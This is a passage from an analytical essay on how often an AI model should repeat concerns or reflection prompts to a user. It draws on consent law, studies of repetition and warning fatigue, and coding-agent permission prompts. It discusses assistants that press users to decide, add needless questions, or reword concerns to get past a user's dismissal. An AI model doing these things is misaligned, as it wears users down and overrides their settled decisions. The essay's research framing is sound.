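Most of the parties that these laws restrain benefit when people agree to their requests. Gatekeepers want data, collectors want money and traders want a sale. A reflection prompt is presented as helping the user, and it may do so. It could therefore seem wrong to apply a rule written for cookie banners to an assistant that asks someone to reconsider a decision about their pension.

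If a limit is too strict, a website that has to wait six months to ask about cookies loses some data, but a user whose assistant has to keep quiet about a pension may lose her retirement money. A user's refusal of consent also protects her for as long as it stands, because a gatekeeper may not combine her data without her consent. But if she plans to resign, the assistant's silence does not stop the plan from going ahead. A lawmaker can therefore reasonably be stricter with requests for consent than with warnings.

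But under the debt-collection rules, a good claim doesn't exempt anyone from the limit. The collector may be right that the woman owes the money, and she may be better off paying before the interest mounts. The rules still restrict his calls, because the eighth call in a week is the same burden on her whether or not the debt is real. An assistant that is right about her savings is in a similar position, but with even less of a claim on her, since she owes it nothing.

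A company can easily claim to be helping. Companies that want permission to track users often say that tracking will improve the users' experience. An AI company could also gain from extra warnings if they protected it against complaints or kept a conversation going. Users can't check a company's motive, so a rule that exempted every prompt meant to help would soon exempt nearly all of them.

The transfer is strongest where an assistant needs permission to do something. When it asks whether it may hold her resignation until Monday, it is in the gatekeeper's position, because it can't act unless she agrees. A ban on asking again for the same purpose fits that case very well, and after her first refusal it would have spared her the two further requests that ended in a weary "fine".

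### Waiting periods in short conversations

The specific numbers transfer badly to a conversation that may last only forty minutes. Under the debt-collection rules, an assistant whose question about savings went unanswered could ask it six more times that evening. If the woman did answer, the assistant would have to wait a week, and by then she might have sent off the pension form. A one-year wait would effectively bar the assistant from asking again in the same conversation. If the wait carried over to later conversations and she refused to discuss savings in March, the assistant still couldn't raise the subject in June.

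These laws also depend on the subject staying the same. A gatekeeper's request for consent has a stated purpose, so a regulator can compare this year's request with last year's. A conversation about starting a business might move from savings to rent, a supplier and a pension, all of which concern money. If they count as one subject, the user's answer about savings rules out a later question about her pension, even though nobody had mentioned a pension when she answered. If they count as four, the assistant can ask four times about what she experiences as the same worry.

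Measuring a limit in events makes more sense than measuring it in days. The assistant would treat a concern as closed once the woman answered it and reopen it after a material change, however soon either happened. But the assistant would then have to judge what counts as a material change, and fixed limits were supposed to avoid that kind of judgment.

A maximum number of prompts per conversation could restrain that judgement. If the maximum were three, even a model that could always find new reasons to prompt would have to stop there, and the woman would know it. But the assistant might use all three on her font, her business name and the tone of her letter, and have none left when she reaches the pension. It could keep one in reserve for a step she can't undo. An assistant might also treat the maximum as an allowance and prompt her three times even when it has nothing useful to ask.

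Waiting periods are more useful between conversations. If she returns every evening for a month, a limit of one question about savings per conversation allows thirty questions. A rule against reopening the subject on later evenings unless her circumstances changed would prevent this. It would work only if the assistant, or the software around it, recorded the assistant's questions and her answers.

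## Whether asking again persuades or wears people down

An assistant that asks the woman about savings every evening for a month may eventually get a different answer. The four views disagree partly because they assume different reasons for the change. If she has noticed something she had missed, a rule allowing only one question would have kept her from a better decision, but if she is just tired of the subject, it would have protected her.

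Repeated requests can succeed even when each one is weak. Suppose each request has a 10% chance of getting a user to give way only because she wants the requests to stop. Her chance of giving way at some point during *n* requests is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% after five requests and 65% after ten.

The 10% is invented, and the sum also assumes that each request is independent of the ones before it, as if she forgot every refusal. Real people may run out of patience, or dig in, or differ so much from one another that an average means little. Each of these assumptions gives a different total, though all of them start from the same 10%:

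| What happens to the chance of giving way | After 1 request | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| It rises by five points each time, as patience runs out | 10% | 68% | 98% |
| It halves each time, as people dig in | 10% | 18% | 19% |
| One person in ten gives in at once and the others never do | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, asking again achieves nothing, because everyone who was going to give in did so at the first request. In every case, a company that tested a single request would see 10% of its users give in, so it couldn't tell whether a tenth of them or nearly all would give in after ten requests.

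The same arithmetic applies when people change their minds for good reasons. If each question gave her a 10% chance of noticing the gap in her budget, 41% of people like her would notice it within five questions, and a researcher who counted only changed plans would see the same curve. To tell persuasion from attrition, the researcher would also have to find out whether people had a reason for changing their minds and whether they stood by the change once the questions stopped. Most available studies leave out at least one of these checks.

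### A career agent that asked again

The closest evidence about conversational AI comes from a randomized trial that Serena Soh and colleagues ran in 2025, and from *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027), which audited the trial's transcripts. Young adults in the trial reflected on their careers over four days. They chose a career goal on the first day, an obstacle and a strategy on the second, and three concrete steps on the third. On the last day they imagined their future selves and the people who would support them.

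Soh and colleagues ran the trial first with 165 students and then with 277 people from an online panel, whom they matched to the US census on age, gender and ethnicity and of whom 224 completed it. About half of the participants answered questions in conversation with an agent that ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The others answered nearly identical questions in a static online form, a kind of guided journal.

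In the larger study, the people who had talked to the agent were slightly less settled in their careers than the journalers. On a standardized scale where 0 means no difference, they scored .07 lower on making career commitments, .07 lower on identifying with their commitments and .08 lower on exploring their choices in depth. Their career doubt was .04 higher. These differences are small, and a few others are hard to call good or bad. For example, the agent's users were a little more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring more widely. The two groups had written about the same amount, roughly 1,400 words each, so the journalers hadn't simply done more writing.

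Nepal and colleagues coded all 17,930 turns from both studies to find out what the agent had done to bring this about. Two people independently coded the same 200 turns, and language models whose labels matched theirs closely enough coded the rest. The coding scheme counted a "demand to decide" whenever the agent asked someone to settle on one goal, obstacle, strategy or step. It also rated how certain people sounded when they stated a position. "Maybe something with art, I really don't know" scored 1, and saying outright that they intended to apply to a nursing programme in January scored 5.

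The form covered the same decisions, but it presented each question once and accepted any answer. The agent pressed for more specific answers. In one exchange, paraphrased by Nepal and colleagues, it asked whether seeking advice or applying widely would work better for landing a better-paid job. The participant said a combination of both. The agent praised this answer, then asked which they would realistically try first. The participant guessed asking for advice, "maybe next week".

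In the larger study, people answered 1,145 of the agent's demands to decide, and 15.3% of the answers, or about 175, were not decisions. People combined the options, as in that exchange, or said they didn't know. The agent almost always asked again. After that, 55% of these exchanges ended in a commitment, and one in nine ended with the person describing obstacles or frustration. The commitments had a mean certainty of 3.82 out of 5, about half a point below the means for all decisions made on demand (4.31) and for decisions people volunteered (4.35).

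Asking again seems to have worn people down, since they decided when pressed but didn't sound convinced. However, the people who hesitated were probably less sure to begin with, and might have sounded just as unsure if the agent had waited until the next day. The transcripts don't show which explanation is right, because the agent hardly ever let a hesitation pass, so there is almost nobody to compare them with.

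### Demands to decide and later doubt

Nepal and colleagues also found that, among the 107 people in the larger study with complete data, those who had received more demands to decide reported more doubt about their career plans at the end of the programme (β = .25, 95% confidence interval .14 to .36). Someone who received one standard deviation more demands than average ended about a quarter of a standard deviation more doubtful, after adjusting for age, gender and initial doubt. The result held after also adjusting for how many messages people wrote and how long they spent.

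It was the only one of 32 such results to remain statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When Nepal and colleagues left out the planning day, which had the most demands, the figure fell to .13. In the smaller study, of 51 people, it was .10, which chance could easily produce. Nothing the agent did predicted how people felt a month later. Before opening the data on how people saw their choices afterwards, the researchers also wrote down their predictions that people who faced more demands would keep more career options open and feel more torn by other people's advice. The data supported neither prediction.

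The figure of .25 is based on every demand to decide, including the first request about each goal or step. When Nepal and colleagues counted only repeated demands, the link with doubt was about half as strong (β = .12) and no longer statistically significant. The audit is therefore better evidence against asking people for many decisions than against repeating a request.

Nepal and colleagues also did not assign the demands at random. The agent asked again because people hadn't chosen, so indecisive people would receive more demands and might well have ended up more doubtful whatever the agent did. Adjusting for initial doubt removes only part of this problem. Nepal and colleagues recognize this and describe pressure to decide as the best-supported explanation in their data, not as a proven cause.

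The agent also pushed undecided people towards a decision, whereas an assistant raising concerns about savings would be asking the woman in the example to reopen one she has already made. Reflection prompts of that kind hardly appear in the transcripts. In the larger study, the agent was instructed to ask "gently challenging" questions, but it raised a doubt that the person hadn't mentioned in only 1.2% of its turns. More than half of the participants received no challenges in four days.

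Doubt also means something different in her case. The career programme was meant to help people commit, so extra doubt counted against the agent. If the woman's money will run out five months before her launch, some doubt might be useful. It would be a bad sign only if it came from the number of questions rather than the gap in her funding.

The agent treated an answer as though the person hadn't given one, and that finding does carry over. One participant noticed that it "sometimes would just rephrase their questions rather than asking new things". Nepal and colleagues advise designers to have an agent ask for a decision once, and to accept "I'm not sure", a mixture of options or a wish to decide later as an answer. They also advise against praising an option while asking someone to choose, which the agent did in 45% of its demands. To support asking only once, they say that asking a second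 time produced weaker commitments than waiting, but the agent waited too rarely for their data to establish this. The advice is still easy to follow, and the journalers lost nothing by answering each question once.

### Older experiments on repetition

In experiments published in 1979, John Cacioppo and Richard Petty had students listen to the same persuasive message one, three or five times. Agreement rose and then fell as the number of repetitions increased. Students who heard the message more often remembered more of it, so forgetting can't explain the fall. Cacioppo and Petty thought the early repetitions gave people more chance to consider the arguments, and the later ones bored or irritated them until they began to argue back.

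The early part of that curve is the best support in this older work for asking again. Cacioppo and Petty added to that support in 1989, when they reported that moderate repetition made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. We would expect this result if people used the extra hearings to think. If repetition had simply worn them down, the weak arguments should have become more persuasive too.

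The number of times people hear a message before their agreement peaks seems to vary a lot. In 2015, Susanne Schmidt and Martin Eisend combined the results of many advertising experiments and found that attitudes were most favourable after about ten exposures. This doesn't justify an assistant mentioning savings ten times, because an advertisement doesn't wait for a reply, and the people in these experiments hadn't already told the advertiser that they had thought about it. A question that calls for an answer every time probably becomes tiresome sooner, though these experiments can't show how much sooner.

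Gisli Gudjonsson, a psychologist who studied false confessions, measured something closer to being worn down. In the test he published in 1984, an interviewer reads a short story about a robbery aloud and asks twenty questions about it, most of them misleading. Regardless of how well the person did, the interviewer then tells them firmly that they made mistakes and must answer all the questions again more accurately. Gudjonsson called the number of changed answers "shift". The person learns nothing new about the robbery between the two rounds, so a changed answer is a response to the interviewer.

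"Are you sure?" faintly conveys the same message, because people don't usually repeat a question when they are happy with the answer. The comparison is loose, though, because Gudjonsson combined repetition with open criticism, so his test can't show what repetition does alone. He also tested memory of a story, whereas the woman knows her own plans better than anyone who might question them.

The form of the question may also matter. Debra Poole and Lawrence White (1991) asked children and adults about an incident they had witnessed, repeating the questions within the same interview. Repeating open questions made little difference to the answers, but four-year-olds often changed their answers when interviewers repeated a yes-or-no question. Adults are much less suggestible than four-year-olds, so this is weak evidence for how an assistant should behave. It does fit the earlier suggestion that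 "how many months of expenses have you saved?" is a better question than "are you sure?"

William Miller and colleagues (1993) studied what happens when an alcohol counsellor pushes a client. They assessed the drinking of 42 problem drinkers, and counsellors delivered the results in either a confrontational style or a more sympathetic one that followed the client's lead. Clients resisted more under the confrontational style, and the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later.

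This last result does not prove that confrontation backfires, although people often cite it that way. It has the same weakness as the link between demands and doubt. Miller and colleagues assigned the two styles at random, and the styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking. The link with confrontation appeared only when they compared individual sessions, and a counsellor may well confront a client more because the client is denying a serious problem. It is safer to conclude that confrontation produced more arguing during the sessions and no better results afterwards.

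### Reactance to chatbot advice

People sometimes resist advice, regardless of its merits, because it seems to threaten their freedom to choose, a reaction psychologists call reactance. If repeated questions provoke it, they may leave the woman more attached to her plan, and the figures would be closer to those in the table row where people dig in.

*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) tested how the wording of a chatbot's advice affects reactance. The study asked 158 people to imagine that they had resolved to do something sensible, such as eating better because of high blood pressure, and were now about to do the opposite. Each person told a chatbot what they intended, and the chatbot tried to correct them in one of three styles. The direct version told people what they should and shouldn't do. The polite version asked whether they had considered an alternative. The third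 version hesitated and voiced disapproval as if by accident, then made a softer suggestion.

On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the threat to their freedom at 2.75 for the direct style and 2.00 for the polite one, and their anger at 2.45 and 1.73. The direct chatbot bothered people more, but on average not very much. What people said they would do differed more between the two styles. After direct advice, 52% of responses described no effect on the person's intention and 11% described a change of plan, compared with 27% and 33% after polite advice. The style with the staged slips fell in between on intentions, though people found it as threatening as the direct style.

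One participant said the direct chatbot made them want to watch TV "just to spite the algorithm", even though they knew it was right. This is a problem for anyone who thinks an assistant should persist because its concern is sound, since the chatbot's phrasing made the participant less willing to act on a reason they accepted.

Cox and colleagues gave each person only one piece of advice per scenario, so their experiment tested the style of the advice but not the effect of repeating it. A polite question may begin to feel like an order by the third time. The experiment also relied on imagined decisions, and people may be more willing to give up an imaginary burger than a real one.

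In research by Carpenter and Pascual, people found a direct request less threatening, and complied more often, when it ended by telling them they were free to refuse. An assistant can add "it's your decision" when it warns a user about savings, but if it asks again after she has decided, she has good reason to stop believing the phrase.

Several people called the polite chatbot bland, and one said they would probably forget what it told them, which could be a reason to repeat a gentle warning. But people said the polite advice made them stop and think about as much as the other styles did, so they didn't seem to have ignored the content even if the tone was forgettable.

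### Annoyance and compliance

Research on nagging in apps and websites often measures how irritated people are, which doesn't show whether they gave in. For *Dark Patterns in Online Shopping*, Voigt, Schlögl and Groth (2021) built two versions of a fictitious clothes shop and asked 204 people to buy a hoodie. In one, a pop-up appeared on every product page and again at the shopping cart, inviting shoppers to visit the sales section. They had to accept or close it before continuing. The other had no pop-ups.

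People who used the shop with pop-ups rated their annoyance at 3.44 out of 5, against 2.34 in the shop without manipulative designs, and they trusted the brand less. The shop with pop-ups also used four other manipulative designs, such as slipping a record into the basket, so the difference can't all be attributed to the pop-ups. They probably caused much of it, since more than 75% of the people who explained a bad experience remembered them as particularly annoying. Voigt and colleagues don't report how many shoppers went to the sales section because of the pop-ups.

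Their other results show that how annoying people find a design is a poor guide to whether they comply with it. One design was a confusingly worded box that people had to tick if they did *not* want a newsletter. Those who noticed the box found it less annoying than the pop-ups, yet it raised subscriptions by 12%.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured compliance in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They gave 22 people tasks on imitation websites, each of which contained one manipulative design. When people worked alone, 83.3% of those who met the nagging design resisted it and carried on. Only about a dozen people did that task alone, so probably two of them gave in. Only 33.3% avoided a setting that the website had already chosen for them, and 20% avoided a design that disguised important information.

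The study is much too small to establish a rate, but the pattern makes sense. People can see nagging and refuse it, but they may never notice a pre-ticked box. The study can't show what repetition added, because no version of the website asked only once. It also doesn't follow that five in six users would hold out against an assistant. The websites pushed people to do something they hadn't planned to do, and people could refuse by ignoring the request. When an assistant questions a resignation letter, the user may have to answer before she gets the help she came for.

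Annoyance matters even if nobody gives in. If an assistant irritates the woman with questions about savings, she may trust it less when it later warns her about tax on her pension, or she may take the pension form to another assistant and get no warning. An experiment that counted only changed decisions would miss these effects.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

None of the studies so far has randomly varied repetition in a conversation about a person's own decision and checked later whether the person stood by what they had done. A single experiment could do all of this, and it wouldn't be technically difficult.

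The participants would make real decisions with modest stakes, such as how to spend or save part of their study payment. An assistant would help each person carry out the decision and raise one clear concern about it. After the person answered, the researchers would randomly assign them to hear the concern again zero, one or four times. They would also randomize whether the person received relevant new facts, to separate the effect of new information from the effect of repetition. People who heard the concern only once could still get those facts, perhaps as a line in a budget without any comment.

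Some of the concerns should also be wrong. If half of the participants had a plan with a real flaw and the other half had a sound plan that only looked risky, the researchers could see whether repetition helped people tell the difference. If people were persuaded by good reasons, mostly those with flawed plans should change them, whereas if they were worn down, people in both groups would. In that case, the difference between the groups' rates of change should also shrink with more questions, because someone who only wants the questions to stop has little reason to care whether the concern is justified.

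A week later, someone other than the assistant would ask participants whether they still agreed with their final choice and why, and would offer them a free chance to reverse it. The assistant should not take part, because its presence might make people expect the questions to start again. The researchers should also check what people understood at the time, because counting changed plans would miss anyone who had only given empty assurances.

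It is better to measure endorsement among everyone in each group than only among those who changed their plans. The people who changed their plans after four more questions would include some who would never have given way to one, so they would not be comparable to those who changed after a single question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that asking once more leads 10% of a group to change their plans, and 8% of the group still endorse the change a week later. Asking four more times leads 30% to change, and 9% still endorse it. For every hundred people, the three extra questions would have produced one more change that people endorsed and nineteen more that they didn't. If 27% still endorsed the change instead of 9%, the defenders of persistence would have a strong case.

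Such an experiment would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in any of these outcomes. With three levels of repetition, each tested with and without new facts, that comes to nearly 1,800 people, and comparing flawed plans with sound ones would require more. An AI company could recruit that many users in a day, though it should tell them they are in a study.

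Researchers could also start with a more limited test. The career agent almost always asked again when people hesitated, so a new study could run the same programme but choose at random, at each hesitation, whether the agent asks again or accepts the answer and moves on. This would fix the audit's main weakness, and Nepal and colleagues say they hope somebody will test whether pressure to decide causes doubt. Their larger study had only about 175 such hesitations, so a new one would need many more participants to detect a small or moderate effect.

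Neither experiment would directly show what happens when someone is about to leave her job or cash out her pension, because researchers can't reasonably badger people about such decisions to see who gives in. They would have to judge how far results from small decisions apply to large ones. People might hold out longer when a plan matters more to them, or they might be more anxious about it and easier to unsettle.

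## Whether repeated prompts still make people think

Questions can only wear someone down if she takes them in. By the fourth mention of savings, the woman who is leaving her job may be typing "yes, fine" before she reaches the end of the sentence. If so, she learns nothing from the question and feels little pressure from it, and she may get used to dismissing the assistant's later questions too.

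Her "yes, fine" could have several causes. One is consent fatigue: after an evening of choosing budgets, fonts and dates, she may have less care left for any question, even a new one. Another is habituation, which can affect even someone who is fresh and willing, because people respond less to a recurring signal whether they mean to or not. The third is deliberate dismissal. She may have stopped reading the assistant's questions because she noticed that she rarely learns anything from them.

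Dismissing a prompt without reading it properly can be sensible. If each prompt takes ten seconds to read and one in two hundred matters, a user would have to read for over half an hour to find that one.

The causes need different remedies. Rest helps with fatigue, and a prompt that looks different may get past habituation. Neither does much for a user who dismisses prompts on purpose, since she needs some evidence that they have become worth reading. But all three causes produce the same quick click, which is all that most studies record.

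### Cookie banners

EU law requires websites to get a visitor's consent before using tracking cookies, small files that let companies follow people's browsing. Consent has to be specific, and websites have no common place to record an answer, so each site asks separately. Many store the answer in a cookie, so when someone deletes her cookies to protect her privacy, those sites ask her again.

Custers, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2022), in *The role of consent in an algorithmic society*, explain why companies rely so heavily on consent when data protection law offers other grounds for using personal data. Regulators generally don't accept marketing as a sufficient reason for intrusive tracking. Recorded consent is also safer for a company than arguing that its interests outweigh the visitor's, because a regulator might reject that argument.

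Legiscope, a company that sells privacy-compliance software, estimated in 2024 that the average European sees about 1,020 cookie banners a year, or nearly three a day. The figure is rough because it assumes 100 website visits a month and banners on 85% of sites.

*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments on how people deal with these requests. In the first, 228 people in the UK thought they were judging the visual design of eight news websites. Each site opened with a banner asking to track them, and the text offered no benefit for agreeing. The researchers varied three design tricks: selecting "Agree" in advance, colouring the "Agree" button, and hiding the refusal behind a button marked "Manage options".

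None of the tricks had a clear effect, because most people accepted tracking even on the site without them. Across all sites, people accepted tracking in 93.8% of cases, and only 4% of people gave different answers on different sites. They said they had read the whole text in 10.1% of cases, skimmed it in 49.6% and not read it at all in 40.3%. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated how much thought they had given their choices at 21, though the slider started at zero, which probably lowered their ratings.

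In the second experiment, the researchers used the same tricks on 255 people, but to favour refusal. Agreement fell to 53.2%. Preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds of a refusal, and hiding "Agree" behind an extra button multiplied them by about two and a half. But people reported reading hardly any more than in the first experiment, with 11.8% of banners read in full and 40% not at all. The extra refusals therefore seem to come more from the layout than from thought. People also misremembered their choice more often, in 15.3% of cases, up from 2.6%.

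Graßl and colleagues suspect that years of banners had conditioned people to click "Agree", so the tricks in the first experiment had little further effect. The researchers couldn't confirm this because they didn't vary how many banners people had seen before. The participants may also have seen little reason to guard their data on a site that appeared for three seconds.

Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell found more direct support for conditioning in a field experiment published in 2010. They showed different versions of a consent request to about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users were more likely to accept when the request looked more like a software licence agreement, which most had presumably clicked through many times. If an assistant begins a concern with "Before you go ahead, it's worth considering", a user may likewise skip the rest, even in her first conversation with it,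 because she has learned from other products what usually follows.

Schermer, Custers and van der Hof (2014), in *The crisis of consent*, argued that stricter rules can make this worse. The EU's draft General Data Protection Regulation called for more explicit consent, and Schermer and colleagues predicted that the extra requests would lead to "consent desensitisation" and so weaken the protection that consent was supposed to give. In 2022, Custers, Schermer and other colleagues returned to the argument. They wrote that a consent request should work partly as a warning that a choice has consequences, but that the daily volume of requests numbs people to the warning, an effect they call "safeguard inflation".

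The comparison with money is a good one because, although a single consent request may be worth having, each new one slightly lowers the value of all the others, and the website that adds it bears almost none of that loss. Cookie studies are consistent with this account, though they don't show how much attention each additional request uses up. An AI company has more reason than a website to care, because a user whose assistant asks her about a font may later need a warning from it about her pension.

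### Security warnings and medical alerts

People start to habituate to warnings very early. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues reported in 2015 that when people in a brain scanner saw the same security warning repeatedly, activity in their visual areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling after that. A weaker response to a familiar picture doesn't prove that people are ignoring it, since they may just recognize it faster.

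Anthony Vance and colleagues, including Anderson, therefore followed people for longer in work published in 2018. They combined brain scans with eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined but recovered at least partly between days. In a separate three-week experiment, people saw permission warnings when they installed apps on their own mobile devices. They became much less likely to heed the warnings, which makes it harder to dismiss the brain scan results as mere familiarity.

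But people don't ignore every warning. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings. They clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about a website's security certificate, compared with 33% of Firefox's. One possible reason is that Firefox remembered exceptions by default, so users didn't see the same warning again when they returned to a site they had already accepted. The browsers' warnings also differed in appearance and in the number of clicks needed to proceed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

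Medical alerts allow a more important check, because reviewers can go back to the patient's records and judge whether a doctor was right to override one. Karen Nanji and colleagues did this for outpatients in 2014. Prescribers had received 157,483 alerts about drugs they were ordering, and overrode 52.6% of them. Reviewers judged about 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate, so nearly half looked like mistakes. The average hides a large difference between types of alert:

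| Type of alert | Share that prescribers overrode | Share of those overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergies | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuited to the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |

Doctors overrode these two alerts at similar rates, but the rates alone don't show whether the overrides were justified. Doctors were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts, perhaps because the records included old or trivial reactions, but nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. Similarly, if users dismiss 80% of an assistant's questions about savings, they may be careless, or the assistant may be asking people who have plenty of savings.

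Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied repeated reminders in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians. The clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received in the same appointment. Acceptance also fell by about 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. Clinicians' response to a newly introduced alert didn't decline over the months, so long use alone doesn't seem to explain the drop in acceptance. These are associations, and patients with complicated illnesses generate many reminders as well as good reasons to override them. The results still suggest that repeats about the same patient are a sensible place to start cutting.

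### Permission prompts from coding agents

AI systems that write and run software often ask permission before they act. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these prompts, and an earlier figure was 93%. Neither figure proves that people are inattentive, because a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command was safe.

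Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

Attention seems to have fallen by more than two thirds during a session, yet even early on, about five in six testers approved something they shouldn't have, perhaps out of a habit they already had. They also worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. The company was also explaining why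 it would replace most of these prompts with an automated check, so it would help if researchers with no stake in the product confirmed the result.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They presumably see fewer plans than permission requests, but plans also give them more to disagree with, so repetition can't explain the whole difference. Still, the higher rejection rate for plans shows that the same people, using the same product, haven't lost the ability to object.

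*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey in which 107 respondents answered questions about permissions. Of these respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people may well understate this. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. They appear to save their attention for requests that look risky. This works only if dangerous requests look dangerous, and the testers' results give some reason to doubt that they do.

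Other users avoid seeing the prompts. In a study of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they use "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, 80 of which involved automatic approval. Without it, these users would have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Another 31 reports involved prompts that showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files, so reading them wouldn't have helped much.

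This is deliberate dismissal, and it can do more damage than fatigue or habituation, because a user who has switched prompts off won't see the one that matters, which a tired user might still notice. The woman could do the same by telling her assistant never to question her plans again, and she would be more likely to do so after the fourth question about savings than after the first.

### Prompts that are good for people

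Reflection prompts are meant to help the user, whereas most cookie banners ask for something the website wants and most permission prompts interrupt a job the user wants done. People may still dismiss reflection prompts out of habit. In *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), 29 people carried out tasks on real consumer websites into which the researchers had inserted manipulative designs. People got past the pop-up advertisements 86% of the time. In interviews afterwards, several described dismissing such things without reading them, and one said of anything that pops up: "my automatic instinct, even if it's good for me, is to close it."

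That reflex is a useful defence against advertisements, and the participant understood its drawback. Guo and colleagues interviewed young, well-educated, frequent online shoppers about websites, so the reflex may be weaker elsewhere. A question in a chat also can't be dismissed by clicking in its corner, but a user can just as easily learn to skip the last paragraph of every reply.

In the HeartSteps trial, published in 2019, Predrag Klasnja and colleagues tested prompts that people had signed up to receive. They gave 44 adults a phone app that suggested ways to be active, tailored to circumstances such as the weather and their location. Five times a day for six weeks, the app randomly either sent a suggestion or didn't, and the researchers compared people's steps over the next 30 minutes in the two cases. Because the app randomized each time, they could see how the effect changed as people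 received more suggestions.

At the start of the trial, a suggestion raised steps in the next half hour by 66%, or 167 steps. Over the whole six weeks, the average gain was 14%, or 35 steps, which fell just short of statistical significance. Suggestions to take a walk raised steps by 107% at first and 24% on average, so their effect also faded. Suggestions to get up and move for a short time had no detectable effect.

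This is good evidence that even a prompt people want can lose most of its effect within weeks, but weaker evidence about why. People may have stopped reading the suggestions, or they may have read every one and grown tired of walking. The trial measured steps, not whether people thought about the suggestions, so someone who considered a suggestion and sensibly decided to stay at her desk would look the same in the data as someone who never saw it.

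A follow-up trial, HeartSteps II, randomizes suggestions for a year, according to its protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*. That could be long enough to show whether the effect settles at a lower level or disappears. In a much smaller pilot, *A Theory-Informed, Personalized mHealth Intervention for Adolescents (Mobile App for Physical Activity)*, the effect on heart rate after 30 minutes was significant in the second week and gone by the third. The analysis included fewer than twenty adolescents, so this change could easily be chance.

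### How to get attention back

Sending fewer prompts is the obvious remedy, but a designer has to choose which ones to drop, and the most-dismissed prompts aren't always the right ones. As the table of medical alerts shows, a hospital that removed the alerts doctors override most would lose the kidney alerts along with the allergy alerts. It should remove the alerts that doctors are right to override. To find the prompts that users are right to dismiss, an AI company could check, with users' permission, which dismissed concerns later turned out to be justified.

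Better timing should also help. Attention to security warnings partly recovered overnight, so a concern that can wait until the next day may get more attention then. Tying a concern to the step it affects, which is already part of the new-reason view, should also make it harder to dismiss.

Variation is the remedy for habituation with the best experimental support. When Vance and colleagues changed the appearance of their warnings between exposures, attention declined less, and after three weeks people on mobile devices still heeded the varied warnings at a high rate. This looks easy to apply to an assistant, since a language model can vary its wording.

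Rewording a repeated question could bring back pressure along with attention. Once the woman has learned to skip questions about savings, ignoring them protects her from being worn down by repetition. If the assistant rewords the question so that she doesn't recognize it, she has to read it, work out what it means and find an answer again. Unless the new wording adds a fact, the assistant has bypassed that protection without giving her anything new to consider. A security warning raises this problem less because it usually concerns a hazard she hasn't yet considered, whereas she has already answered the question about savings.

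It seems safer to vary prompts by importance. The assistant could mention small matters in passing, within the work, and keep one distinctive form for steps the user can't undo, so that she learns what that form means. This works only if the assistant uses the form rarely, and a model that overestimates stakes would soon use it too often for it to keep its meaning.

Designers can also use safeguards that don't rely on people's attention. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw, and it did equally well late in a session. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a smaller change, limiting "Always Allow" to part of what a tool can do, so people who click it just to dismiss a prompt grant less access. Seat-belt chimes are similar because drivers don't have to read anything to know what the noise is for. These approaches don't transfer well to the decision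 to resign, because no program can detect a resignation that the woman will regret.

Asking users to write their own rules in advance doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that the users wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approving each action or letting a model decide. People set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make those decisions while they were busy.

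### The price of an unneeded prompt

If pointless questions make people give less attention to later prompts, they do more harm than the few seconds each takes to answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning about the pension has a one in five chance of preventing a loss of 1,000 units if the woman reads it, and that each pointless prompt before it makes her a tenth less likely to read it. The warning is worth 200 units to her with no pointless prompts before it, 180 after one, and about 118 after five. So if the assistant first asks whether she is sure about her font, and answering takes one unit of effort, she loses 21 units, one in effort and 20 because she is less likely to read the warning.

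This changes the calculation behind the view that persistence should rise with the stakes, in which a prompt is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *c*, the burden of answering it. The value of *c* should also include what is lost when the user becomes less likely to read later warnings. A question about a font easily fails this test. A first question about savings probably still passes, because running out of money is a serious risk and the conversation might end before anything more serious comes up. A second, identical question is less likely to help and leaves the user with less attention for the pension warning.

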